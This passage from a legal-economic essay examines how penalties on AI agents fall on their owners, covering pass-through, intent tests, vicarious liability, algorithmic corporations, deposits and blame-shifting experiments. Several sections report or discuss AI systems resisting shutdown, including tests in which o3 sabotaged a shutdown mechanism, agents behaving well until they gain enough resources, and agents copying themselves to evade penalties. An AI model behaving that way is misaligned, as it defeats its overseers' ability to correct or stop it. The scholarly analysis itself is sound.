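Tailoring also conflicts with the way Abbott and Sarch expect punishment to deter. In 2019 they thought AI systems would probably not respond to punishment, and they did not expect punishing one system to influence others. They argue that punishing a system could deter developers, owners and users, who would lose its financial benefits if a court had it destroyed. They add that the effect may be stronger if the penalty passes through to the owner.

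On this account, a penalty deters by harming people. A penalty with a pass-through of zero that also did no harm to the developer would deter nobody. Abbott and Sarch could reply that a well-tailored penalty would hit careless developers and spare innocent users. That reply works when somebody was careless, but a Hard AI Crime is a case in which they can find no culpable person. Anyone the penalty deters in such a case is either innocent or someone whose guilt a court cannot establish.

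They also say that spillover may be less of a concern in these cases, because punishing the AI may have little connection to harming innocent people. This is plausible for an abandoned program that nobody owns, but the weaker the connection, the fewer people the penalty can deter.

An agent that maximises its principal's profit could respond to a fine, but only because the fine reduces that profit, so the penalty still falls on a principal who may be innocent.

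### Intended and foreseen harm

An intent ban requires a way to distinguish harm that an AI system aims at from harm that it only foresees. Abbott and Sarch borrow one from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend an outcome watch for signs of success or failure and adjust their conduct to make the outcome more likely. For example, a driver who intends to hit a pedestrian will swerve toward the pedestrian if they move, but a driver who only foresees that a trip will wear down his tyres won't choose a rougher road to wear them down faster.

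Harm can be intentional without being the final goal. Someone who kills a relative for an inheritance kills intentionally, because the killing is the means of getting the money. Abbott and Sarch imagine a self-driving car that hits pedestrians to reduce the shadows on the road, which improves other measures of its driving. They suspect this counts as hitting people intentionally, though they acknowledge the distinction between means and side effects may be unworkable.

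Bratman's account suggests a test for whether a penalty uses an owner's loss as a means. Suppose Ana's agent gets Ben's agent suspended, and a relative then gives Ben 20 dollars a day to replace his lost sales. If Ana's agent was only trying to stop the thefts, the gift doesn't change its plan. If it responds by seeking a longer suspension, it was using Ben's loss as a means. A penalty that exists only to deter a fully loyal agent always fails this test, because it works only if Ben suffers. A penalty on something the agent itself acts to keep can pass, because it would still deter the agent if Ben lost nothing.

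An outsider can sometimes apply the test without reading the AI system's code, by comparing how long different sellers are suspended for the same fault. This is useful because Abbott and Sarch expect an inquiry into an AI's intentions to need difficult and perhaps prohibitively expensive expert testimony. A protective suspension should last as long as the repair, whatever the seller earns. The length of a deterrent suspension depends on the seller's income. Deterring Ben's agent takes five days, but one day is enough for the agent of a seller who clears 100 dollars a day. A marketplace that gives richer sellers shorter suspensions for the same fault is probably using lost income as a deterrent.

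The intent ban can also be too permissive. It would let Ana's agent shut down a server that hosts forty other shops in order to stop one thieving agent, because her agent would foresee the damage to those shops but not intend it. Philosophers who distinguish intended from foreseen harm usually add that the foreseen harm must be proportionate to the good the act achieves, a condition that also matters for civilian harm from trade sanctions. An intent ban would need the same condition to protect the owner of Mulligan's expensive robot.

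Kant's principle also differs from the intent ban because it condemns using people *merely* as a means. A shopkeeper uses her customers to earn a living, but she doesn't wrong them, because they agree to the exchange. Suppose Ben joined a marketplace whose terms set a fine for kept deposits. The fine still works by making him lose money, but he accepted that risk in return for access to buyers who trust the marketplace. Abbott and Sarch similarly argue that a court could appropriately pass an AI's sentence on to owners who voluntarily accept responsibility for operating it safely.

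The Kantian objection therefore fits a rule based on fault or consent better than a ban based on intent. Ben's consent counts for less if he had no real alternative, for instance because every marketplace imposes the same fine and he cannot sell his machines anywhere else.

### The case for making principals pay

Courts already make innocent principals pay in some cases. Under vicarious liability, one party is responsible for another's wrong even if it was not at fault, as when an employer pays for damage that a delivery driver causes at work. According to a survey on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the basic economic analysis comes from Lewis Kornhauser and Alan Sykes. They had to explain why it matters whether the law makes the employer or the driver liable if the two can agree between themselves who will finally bear the cost.

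Their answer is that agents often cannot pay and that the parties have limited ability to shift liability. Suppose a driver owns 5,000 dollars and causes 50,000 dollars of damage. If only he is liable, he can lose at most a tenth of the harm, so he takes too little care. His employer has little reason to urge more care, because his liability costs it only the extra wage that compensates him for his own risk. According to FindLaw's description of Sykes's argument, making the employer fully liable gives it the same reason to supervise that Polinsky and Shavell identified.

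An AI agent is an extreme case because it earns no wage. If the law held only the agent liable, Ben would not pay even the small premium that the driver's employer pays. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a human agent who is told to spend no more than 100 dollars on a delivery but spends 150. He may have to cover the excess personally. A software agent can't be penalised in that way, so somebody else has to pay the extra 50 dollars.

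Another argument for letting penalties fall on owners is that they have control over their agents. *Beyond master-servant* (2005), a critique of vicarious liability, argues that organisations ultimately determine whether their agents try to take cost-effective precautions. Ben chose and instructed the selling agent and keeps the profits from its good decisions, so it seems fair that he should bear at least some of the cost of its bad ones.

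This case is strongest for compensation. Vicarious liability ordinarily makes the principal pay for the victim's loss, which here is 100 dollars. Deterrence requires a penalty of 200 dollars when the chance of detection is 50 per cent. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson offers a way to justify the other 100 dollars in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). He argues that it can make sense to sanction members of a group because they are well placed to identify, monitor and control the wrongdoer, whether or not they share the guilt.

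Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, finds that the Athenians also saw collective sanctions mainly as a deterrent, although other scholars had read them as evidence of a primitive belief in collective guilt. Levinson's reasoning supports penalizing Ben only if he can supervise his agent more easily than the marketplace can.

It also gives enforcers a reason to penalise more people. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) models an enforcer who can choose the size of the group to punish, the severity of the punishment and the chance of detection. Suppose a marketplace knows that one of five sellers kept a deposit but not which one. Fining all five is certain to punish the culprit, but it also penalises four sellers who did nothing. The article explains the logic of such sanctions without recommending them, and concludes that self-interest and bigotry often motivate the enforcers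 who use them.

Older law limited what an innocent owner could lose. Mulligan describes noxal surrender, an early medieval practice in which an animal or object that caused death or serious damage went directly to the victim or the victim's family. Under the later English law of deodands, owners usually paid a fine equal to the value of the thing that had killed someone. This limit protects owners from ruin, but how well it deters depends on what the thing is worth. If surrendering the selling agent and its records costs Ben 150 dollars and he also returns the deposit, his expected loss is 125 dollars, which is enough to deter, but if he has kept a backup copy, the surrender costs him almost nothing.

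### Principals who cannot foresee or control what happens

Many users are in a weaker position than an employer with a delivery driver. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) points out that developers, and certainly users, will not always be able to determine what their systems do. It describes engineers who were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever the drone left the circle, someone switched it off and carried it back inside, so it learned that leaving was a good way to get closer to the centre. The engineers' close supervision had caused the problem, and they took a long time to work that out. A user with less training and no access to the code could easily make the same kind of mistake.

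Abbott and Sarch imagine a harder case, in which a university uses an AI agent to buy class materials for new students. The agent learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material and has it delivered to student housing, where students die. The programmers and the university had taken reasonable care. Abbott and Sarch reject making it a crime to develop any system that foreseeably creates some risk of serious harm, because every technology creates such risks and most early developers of the internet would probably have been guilty. They generally prefer civil to criminal liability for harm from AI. That makes sense here, since the university could compensate the families without being convicted of a crime.

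Liability does not always make a principal more careful. Suppose Ben's agent misreads the stock list and ships one broken machine a month, and Ben owes the buyer 100 dollars each time. Checking the agent's orders would take 50 dollars' worth of his time a month. If checking prevents four errors in five, it saves him an average of 80 dollars a month, so it is worth doing. If it prevents only one in five, it saves him 20 dollars, so he does better to pay the buyers. The payments still compensate the buyers, and Ben may give up the agent to avoid them, but they don't give him enough reason to check its orders.

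Civil asset forfeiture lets the state take property used in a crime, such as a car or cash, even from an owner who did nothing wrong. Mulligan says the best argument for it is that it will make owners watch more carefully how others use their property, but she sees little evidence that this benefit outweighs the harm.

She nevertheless thinks robots are different because an autonomous robot causes harm itself, whereas a car is only someone's tool. She compares robots with dangerous dogs, which authorities may destroy over their owners' objections. The difference may explain why a victim would blame the robot, but the owner's loss is the same in either case. The dog comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the Californian statute she cites allows the authorities to destroy a vicious dog as protection, if releasing it would create a significant threat, rather than as a penalty.

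Sometimes the company that provides an agent has more control over it than the user does. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company that provides the agent has an arrangement with the more expensive seller. If that company's interests also led the agent to break a promise to a third party, the company would be a better target for the penalty than the user. But Lemley and Casey warn that dividing responsibility between designers and operators has already proved extremely difficult with self-driving cars.

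Better tools for controlling agents could strengthen the case for penalizing users. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) proposes relying less on incentives and penalties and more on software controls, such as the interfaces through which an agent sends requests to other programs. It also proposes explanations that help users prevent an agent's actions or correct them afterwards. If Ben's software offered to hold every deposit until he confirmed delivery and he turned that feature off, he could no longer say that the theft was beyond his control.

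### Leaving punishment to people

Some of the objection to AI systems punishing humans may be about who decides. A rule could stop Ana's agent from imposing a penalty but let it report the theft to a court or a marketplace with human staff. The agent would send the payment record and delivery data, and a person would hear Ben's side before deciding whether to fine him. Ben could still lose 200 dollars, so his agent would still have a reason to deliver.

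This preserves deterrence while giving Ben someone to appeal to. A human decision-maker can ask whether he ignored earlier complaints, and the delay gives both sides' agents a chance to stop before they delete each other's files. Ana may benefit too. Mulligan argues that victims often want public acknowledgement that someone wronged them, which a court's judgment can provide. She cites research in which people who took an active part in court by telling their own story tended to feel better about the outcome, even though they were less likely to receive as much money. That benefit depends on Ana taking part, and she may not know that her agent has filed a complaint.

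The disadvantages are greatest for small, fast transactions. If a reviewer needs half an hour and earns 40 dollars an hour, each case costs 20 dollars, which may be acceptable for a 100-dollar deposit but not for a two-dollar data purchase. A dishonest agent could take fifty more deposits while the first complaint waits for review, unless buyers' agents are allowed to block payments in the meantime. A court may also be unable to reach a seller who is in another country or whose identity is unknown.

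Delays and dropped cases can make penalties harsher. Suppose buyers notice and report half of all kept deposits, and the marketplace's staff act on 40 per cent of those reports. The chance of a penalty falls from 50 to 20 per cent, so the loss needed to deter a 100-dollar theft rises from 200 to 500 dollars. Fewer principals would pay, but those who did, including any penalised by mistake, would pay much more. The staff could act on more reports by spending less time on each, but a reviewer who approves a recommendation every ten seconds is letting the software decide.

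Agents can also use reports as threats. An agent might demand 50 dollars from Ben, an honest seller, in return for not filing a false complaint. A fair hearing would clear him, but if defending himself takes 60 dollars' worth of his time, he loses less by paying. A strict ban also needs an explicit exception for reports, because an agent that reports Ben to have him fined can foresee that he will end up worse off.

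Abbott and Sarch also leave punishment to human institutions. They conclude that punishing AI directly is not justified and prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with potentially broader civil liability. One of their options is designating a "Responsible Person" who would answer for Hard AI Crimes, perhaps under strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. But they reject strict criminal liability for developers because it punishes the innocent. These two positions are easier to reconcile if the Responsible Person has agreed to the role.

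### Where the four bans disagree

The table compares the four bans, assuming that Ben did not order a theft, had no warning of one and never agreed to a fine. In the third row, his agent acts to protect the score as an end in itself.

| Measure | Strict ban | Intent ban | Restitution cap | Fault-or-consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take back the 100-dollar deposit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
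| Suspend the agent for a two-day repair, costing Ben 40 dollars | Allowed as protection | Allowed | Forbidden if the cap counts every loss | Allowed as protection |
| Lower the agent's score to penalise the agent, costing Ben 60 dollars in sales | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Extend the suspension by three days so that Ben loses another 60 dollars | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

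The restitution cap could be drafted to limit everything Ben may lose or only penalties. A cap on all losses would forbid even the two-day suspension, so his agent could keep taking deposits during the repair. A cap on penalties alone would allow the suspension, but a marketplace could falsely claim that the other three days were also for protection.

If Ben had read three complaints about missing deliveries and ignored them, the fault-or-consent rule would now allow both the lower score and the longer suspension. The other three bans would protect him as before, so his innocence cannot be the whole justification for them. A defender of those bans would need another reason, such as that AI systems are poor judges of guilt or that only people should punish people. Neither reason would prevent the marketplace's staff from fining him after a report.

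If Ben had instead agreed to a 200-dollar fine when he joined, the fault-or-consent rule would let the marketplace collect it without proving that he was careless. The intent ban would still forbid an AI system from imposing the fine in order to make him lose money. If Ben is innocent and agreed to nothing, the lower score is the only penalty in the table that any of the four bans allows. It deters only an agent that has something of its own to protect.

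## Proposals to give AI agents assets of their own to lose

Several legal proposals would give AI agents something of their own to protect, such as money or a licence to operate. Suppose Ben's selling agent had 200 dollars that it needed for its own plans, and would lose that money if it kept Ana's deposit without delivering. It would then have a reason to deliver, even though the penalty would cost Ben nothing. The pass-through would be zero, so even a strict ban would allow the penalty. This works only if the agent acts to keep the money and the money isn't really Ben's.

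### Roman law on slaves who did business

A slave in ancient Rome could run a shop for an owner but could not legally own anything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes how Roman law dealt with this through the *peculium*, a separate fund that an owner let a slave use for business. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. If a slave ran a bakery with a peculium of 1,000 coins and owed 1,500, the creditors could recover only 1,000 from the owner. The fund still belonged to the owner, so the owner bore that loss. But some slaves saved enough in a peculium to buy their freedom, which gave them their own reason to keep the business solvent.

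The peculium mainly covered business debts. For theft and damage, Roman law used noxal surrender, an older form of the medieval practice that Mulligan describes. The victim sued the owner, who could either pay the damages or hand over the slave, and so never had to lose more than the slave's value. An owner whose slave was worth 500 coins would pay for 300 coins' worth of damage but would give up the slave rather than pay 800. The slave had far more to fear, because surrender could mean working for someone he had injured. If Ben hands his selling agent over to Ana, the software has no comparable reason to fear the transfer.

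*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance that an AI agent would need before it could do business. This would guarantee some money for victims. If it also limited liability, as the Roman peculium (a fund that a master let a slave manage) did, the person the agent acts for would know in advance the most they could lose. They would still bear that loss, though, and the agent would not be saving to buy its freedom, as some Roman slaves did.

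The paper also draws on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody comes forward to pay, a court can have the ship or its cargo sold. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. Seizure makes it easier to collect from an owner whom nobody can find, but the owner still loses the ship. If an agent earned enough to pay for its own servers and kept running for years after its owner died, seizing its money would harm no principal, unless the owner's heirs had a claim to it.

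### Companies run by AI systems

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes a more detailed plan in which humans own companies that AI systems run. Each of these "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

The plan is meant to make it possible to identify which AI agent is responsible for an action. In the article's opening story, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult several other companies' models, and together they route the connection through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the models no longer exist and nobody can say which one approved the change.

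The article says that the law needs two kinds of identity to deal with such cases. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty reaches the system whose behaviour it is meant to change. The article gives the example of identical twins, one of whom takes the blame whenever either misbehaves. If the other twin doesn't care about her, punishing her deters nobody. If both are content as long as one succeeds, the law has to punish both. This is why suspending a single copy of Ben's agent may achieve little.

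Thin identity would be enough if holding humans liable always worked. The article gives practical reasons why it may not. For example, a principal may be dead, bankrupt, in another country or hard to find. The article also gives the example of a legal system in which only Wal-Mart is liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart can't watch every employee constantly, but the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to kill anyone. The article argues that AI agents are in a similar position. Their goals come from a mixture of training data, rewards, instructions from the developer and the user, and the situation they are in, so no human fully knows those goals. Checking every decision would also remove the benefit of having an agent.

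The comparison with the employee is more persuasive about information than about penalties, because the employee has savings and a life outside work, while Ben's agent has only what Ben or somebody else gives it. The A-corp is supposed to give the agent something of its own to lose.

An A-corp would act through digital certificates. The owner would give an AI manager a secret key, and the law would treat an action as the A-corp's own if, and only if, it carried the A-corp's certificate. The manager could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to inspect a network without changing it or to spend up to 100 dollars. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the matching public keys, so that a bank or a marketplace could check a permission in a fraction of a second. If a subordinate system with a valid permission broke the law, the A-corp could not escape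 liability by saying that the system had exceeded its job description.

The penalties would work because of what the article calls the resource constraint thesis, which holds that an AI agent needs resources whatever it is trying to do. These include money, energy and, above all, the computing power to run. Even an agent whose only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked needs money to buy the stock. A fine leaves an agent with fewer resources, so an agent that understands this will avoid acts likely to lead to fines.

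The same constraint is supposed to create thick identity without anyone having to inspect the AI systems' goals. A manager that gives full control to a system with different goals risks losing the company's assets, so it will share control only with systems it trusts and give the rest narrow permissions. Some managers will misjudge this, and their A-corps will waste money, run out of computing power and disappear, while better organised ones survive.

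This is a theoretical argument about the long run, and the article has no A-corps to test it on. The failures that drive the selection would also cost owners, suppliers and victims money during the process. How well the threat of a fine works depends on how far ahead an agent looks. If Ben tells his agent to sell the last five machines in his workshop and then stop, the agent has no use for money left after the fifth sale and little reason to protect it.

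### What a fine on an A-corp costs its owner

Suppose Ben puts his selling agent in an A-corp with assets of 1,000 dollars and no debts. Ben's equity, the value of the assets minus the debts, is 1,000 dollars. If a court fines the A-corp 200 dollars, his equity falls to 800 dollars. He never receives a bill, but he is 200 dollars poorer, so the pass-through is 1.

Limited liability makes a difference only when the fine exceeds Ben's equity. If the court orders the A-corp to pay 1,500 dollars, Ben loses 1,000 and the other 500 goes unpaid. If the money was compensation, the victims bear that shortfall. Creditors who had nothing to do with the wrong can lose too. If the A-corp already owes a supplier 300 dollars and is then fined 900, it has 1,000 dollars to cover claims of 1,200. If each claim is paid in the same proportion, the supplier gets 250 dollars and loses 50.

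*How to Count AIs* accepts that owners would be liable up to the value of their stake. It adds that courts could sometimes reach an owner's personal assets, such as when the owner gave the A-corp too little capital or used it to hide a fraud. This weakens the paper's objection to holding humans accountable for harm they could not practicably have prevented, because a fine on the A-corp for such harm also makes its owner poorer.

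One defense of the proposal is that the fine also influences the AI systems running the company, which is a real advantage. If Ben's agent doesn't care about Ben, threatening his personal savings won't deter it, but threatening money it needs for its own plans may. Ben loses the money in both cases, though. The A-corp extends deterrence to disloyal agents and caps what their owners can lose, so it is closer to the peculium than to a penalty that spares humans.

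The cap also limits deterrence. If the A-corp has only 150 dollars, no fine can cost it more than that, and with a 50 per cent chance of detection the agent's expected loss is 75 dollars, less than the 100 it gains. Ben can keep the balance low by paying himself dividends. According to a footnote in the article, an owner might also take out all the assets and close the company.

The possibility that Ben will take dividends weakens the threat of forfeiture even while the money is still there. Suppose the agent has 200 dollars in the A-corp but thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Ben will withdraw the money before the agent can use it. The money is then worth only 120 dollars to the agent, and a 50 per cent chance of forfeiting it counts as a loss of 60 dollars instead of 100. For the fund to protect the agent against Ben's withdrawals as well as penalize cheating, it would have to belong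 to the agent in some stronger sense.

The footnote suggests that an owner might do this by letting the AI managers of a profitable A-corp use some of its assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. If Ben's agent had earned $200 of computing time for a project that didn't interest Ben, a court could cancel that time at almost no cost to him. He would already have paid for it, much as an employer has already paid the wages that an employee may later lose to a fine.

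### Property that no human owns

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein also propose giving some AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Their proposal covers artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They aim to prevent catastrophic conflict between humans and AI, a much larger concern than losing a deposit, but they usefully explain why an agent with nothing to lose is hard to deter.

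Under present law, an AI system belongs to a company that can switch it off or reprogram it. If their goals differ, the company has good reason to do so and the system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Threatening the system with further sanctions does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. If an agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its owner will replace it next month, the threat of deletion for cheating puts at risk only its 10 per cent chance of staying in use.

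Salib and Goldstein don't expect a right not to be switched off to solve this. They doubt that humans could credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, or that either side could enforce a peace treaty, since a successful attack would leave nobody to sue. They put more faith in ordinary trade. A human might give an AI system computing time in return for a medical discovery, and each would receive something it valued more than what it gave up. After many such exchanges, both sides would have a future income that they would lose by attacking. Ana's threat to stop buying from Ben works the same way, except that here the income at risk belongs to the AI system.

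A fine on property that an AI system really owned could have a pass-through of zero, because no human would have a claim to the money. The fine could still harm people who depended on the system, for example if a bankrupt agent failed to deliver goods that Ana had already paid for. A developer that could otherwise keep everything its AI system earned would also lose income if the law let the system keep some of it.

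### Divided loyalties

Kolt warns that an agent with its own money would have divided loyalties, and quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that programming an AI to care about its own resources would artificially create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to manage. For instance, a selling agent that wanted to build up its own fund might accept a lower price for Ben's lathe in return for a payment to itself.

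In a simple model, this conflict is closely tied to deterrence. Suppose Ben's agent values each dollar in its own fund at *w* dollars of Ben's money. Keeping Ana's deposit instead of delivering gains Ben 100 dollars. The marketplace detects half of such thefts. When it does, Ben returns the deposit and the agent loses its whole fund of *D* dollars, to which Ben has no claim. The agent expects cheating to cost 0.5 × (100 + *wD*), so it delivers only if *wD* is at least 100. With a 200-dollar fund, *w* must be at least 0.5.

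But *wD* is also the amount of Ben's money that the agent would sacrifice to save its fund, so any agent that this threat deters would let Ben lose up to 100 dollars. Designers can't avoid this by giving the agent a larger fund that it values less, because the product still has to reach 100. Someone who threatened the agent with a false complaint could extract 100 dollars of Ben's money. Better detection helps a great deal, as it does with ordinary fines. If the marketplace detects nine thefts in ten, a *wD* of about 11 dollars is enough to deter the agent, which would then sacrifice only about that much of Ben's money to save its fund.

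The A-corp proposal partly accepts Kolt's point. It assumes that AI systems already have goals that differ from their owners', because training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers intend. If that is right, a stake uses a conflict that already exists. If developers learn to build fully loyal agents, a stake will have no effect unless it brings back the conflict they removed.

Kolt also warned about agents that resist being shut down. Under agency law, a principal can end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority, which for software may mean switching it off. Resistance would weaken one of Ben's main ways to stop an agent that steals. The agent might also fight a marketplace suspension imposed for good reason.

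Some AI systems have resisted shutdown without having any property to protect. *How to Count AIs* cites 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions were about shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already showed the behaviour resisted more when they were told that the computer held their only copy. The tests suggest that a model's behaviour can depend on what it treats as its own survival, but they do not show whether owning property would make resistance worse.

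The article tries to use this dependence. If AI systems came to regard the A-corp as the thing that survives, an owner could switch off one copy without threatening the company's property or contracts. The article acknowledges that individual copies might still care about their own existence. This approach also doesn't cover the harshest penalty, dissolving the A-corp. Systems that had learned to identify with their company would have strong reason to resist that.

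A related worry is that a hostile AI could behave well until it had gathered enough money to stop obeying. *How to Count AIs* replies that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts can watch and confiscate money in an A-corp more easily than money hidden elsewhere. It also predicts that other A-corps that profit from trade would help contain an attacker. The point about courts is plausible for money that stays in the registered account, but a system planning to break the rules could move the money out beforehand.

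### Copies and new credentials

An agent could also abandon its stake and start again under a new name, as the phoenix companies do. *How to Count AIs* replies that every new A-corp costs money to register and fund, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. AT&T is a weak example because it wants customers to recognise it. A dishonest seller is more like the people the article mentions who hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries.

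Its better reply is that a copy without money can't do much. The copy needs computing power to act, and a careful supplier would prefer a registered customer that it can sue. An agent that gives its copy money has less for itself, which should discourage copying by an agent that wants to carry out its plans itself. This is less of an obstacle for an agent that is happy for a copy to finish the job, especially if the two can share the proceeds of a theft.

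The article therefore proposes eventually requiring AI agents to use A-corps for significant public dealings and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check could share the liability for any harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes adding checks at the companies that provide the underlying language models, which could refuse to run an agent whose credentials appeared on a list of sanctioned agents. These checks would be easier to enforce because there are far fewer such companies than agents, but an agent built on a freely downloadable model could avoid them.

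These checks bring the penalty back to Ben if the registry lists him as the owner and marketplaces refuse to deal with his next A-corp. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also describes a "relational" system that would extend penalties to other agents. It would identify each agent by its place in a network of supervisors and colleagues. If an agent did wrong, the system could restrict the agents supervising it and put its colleagues on probation. Copying the agent would then achieve little, because the copy would need a new place in the network. However, the principals of those other agents might also lose money.

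Deposits can discourage copying without identifying anyone, because each new identity needs a new deposit. But if complaints usually take six weeks to arrive and an agent can withdraw its deposit after two, it can leave with both the buyers' money and its deposit before most of them complain. A fixed deposit also fails against many thefts at once. An agent with a 200-dollar deposit could collect 100 dollars from each of fifty buyers in one day, gaining 5,000 dollars and losing only the 200. The marketplace could instead require 200 dollars for every open order, but a seller who can afford to lock up 200 dollars probably doesn't need a buyer's 100 dollars in advance, and escrow would be cheaper for both of them.

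### Three ways to fund a 200-dollar deposit

Suppose the marketplace Ben uses requires his agent to post a 200-dollar deposit, and takes the deposit if it finds that the agent kept a buyer's money. The marketplace detects half of these thefts, and Ben also has to return what the buyer paid. Who bears the loss of the deposit depends on where the 200 dollars came from.

If Ben pays the deposit from his savings and the marketplace takes it, he loses 200 dollars, just as he would with a fine. The advantages over a fine are that the marketplace already has the money and Ben knows the most he can lose. But even if nothing goes wrong, he loses the interest on his savings, which at 5 per cent would be 10 dollars a year.

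Alternatively, the agent could save the money. If it sets aside one dollar from each 10-dollar profit, it has the full 200 dollars after 200 deals. Ben gives up that profit, but he does so before any wrong takes place, as part of the price of using the agent. If the agent then forfeits the money and can't sell until Ben replaces it, he bears the whole loss. If the agent can carry on without the money, he may bear none of the loss, but he does bear it if the savings would have gone to him when he retired the agent.

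Finally, an insurer could provide the deposit. If the premium is fixed, Ben loses nothing extra when his agent cheats, as with the shared fund that Abbott and Sarch suggest, and the insurer and its other customers bear the cost. If the insurer raises his premium by 60 dollars a year for three years, he pays 180 of the 200 dollars.

For an agent that cares only about Ben, the cost of cheating in the table includes the returned 100-dollar payment. Cheating gains 100 dollars, so the agent delivers only if the expected cost is at least 100 dollars.

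| Source of the deposit | Ben's loss from the forfeit | Who bears the rest | Expected cost of cheating to a loyal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's savings | 200 | Nobody | 150 |
| Agent's earnings, and Ben replaces them | 200 | Nobody | 150 |
| Agent's earnings, and nobody replaces them | 0 | The agent | 50 |
| Insurer with a fixed premium | 0 | The insurer and its customers | 50 |
| Insurer that raises Ben's premium | 180 | The insurer and its customers | 140 |

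The loyal agent delivers only in the three cases where Ben bears most or all of the loss. When nobody replaces the agent's earnings, the deposit deters only an agent that values money in its own fund at least half as much as Ben's money, which is the disloyalty Kolt warns about. Leaving the earnings unreplaced is also the only arrangement in the table that could satisfy a strict ban, because even with a fixed premium, people at the insurer or among its customers bear the loss.

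An insurer can reduce theft in ways that a deposit can't. It might refuse to cover Ben unless his software holds each buyer's payment until delivery, which removes the temptation without taking anything from him. The insurer has a financial reason to find out which precautions work, and it sees claims from many sellers. But an insurer that charged everyone the same and checked nothing would soon attract the most dishonest agents.

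The fault-or-consent rule could permit all five arrangements. If Ben reads the marketplace's terms and deposits 200 dollars, he has accepted the risk of losing the money, even if the marketplace makes a mistake. An insurer has also agreed to bear losses, at a price it set. But consent is doubtful if Ben's agent accepted the terms and Ben never saw them. The A-corp's limited permissions offer a remedy, since an agent allowed to commit at most 100 dollars could not pay a 200-dollar deposit without asking him.

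Consent is also weaker when the law requires the arrangement. If every AI agent has to belong to an A-corp or carry insurance, honest sellers will have to help pay for thefts by other people's agents. Ben could still avoid the cost by selling his machines himself. That is a realistic choice for someone with ten lathes to sell, who can answer his own messages, but a seller with a thousand small listings may not be able to compete without an agent.

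## Experiments on how people punish those who act through machines

If AI agents may only report a theft and people decide the penalty, Ben's expected loss depends on how people treat someone whose software did the stealing. They might punish him less than a seller who stole the deposit himself. Economists have tested whether people are this lenient, at first with human go-betweens and more recently with machines.

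### Delegating to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide. One player, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to two receivers. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who had the same financial interest as he did. One of the receivers could then give up a point, which was all that receiver had after an unfair split, to take away up to seven points from the other players in any combination.

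The table gives the average number of points that receivers took away after an unfair split.

| Who made the unfair choice | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The dictator cut his own loss by more than two thirds by delegating to the second player. The receivers took slightly more in total, but they took most of it from the second player. In another version of the game, the dictator could delegate to a die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. With no other decision-maker to blame, the receivers took less in total, and most of it came from the dictator. He still lost less than the dictators in that version who chose the unfair split themselves, who lost 4.64 points.

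Like the second player, Ben's agent picks actions for their results, but like the die, it has nothing to lose. If people treated it like a die, Ben would suffer about 64 per cent of the penalty for taking the deposit himself. A 200-dollar loss would shrink to 128 dollars. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the average loss would be 64 dollars, which would no longer outweigh the 100-dollar gain.

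The receivers also judged delegation by its outcome. A dictator who delegated to the die lost 2.98 points if it picked the unfair split and 0.56 if it picked the fair one. He had done the same thing in both cases, so the difference was due to luck. Reviewers who applied a fault-or-consent rule to Ben would have to avoid judging him by outcome alone and consider how well he supervised his agent, not just how much Ana lost.

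Delegation protects the delegator from punishment even if the intermediary has little real choice. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. Dictators who acted selfishly through this intermediary still received less punishment than those who acted directly, and the intermediary received more. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a related experiment by Coffman in which an observer could punish only the dictator, and the dictator still lost less if he acted through someone else. Coffman's setup is closer to Ben's situation, since nobody can take money from an agent that has none.

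### Delegating to a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) compared human and machine delegates. They recruited 149 people at a German university in 2019 and gave them ten visual logic puzzles to solve in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another person's payment. The delegate was another participant for 76 people and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Before choosing, everyone saw a chart of how well the possible delegates performed. A random draw picked one of the ten puzzles, and the other person received extra money only if the answer to it was right.

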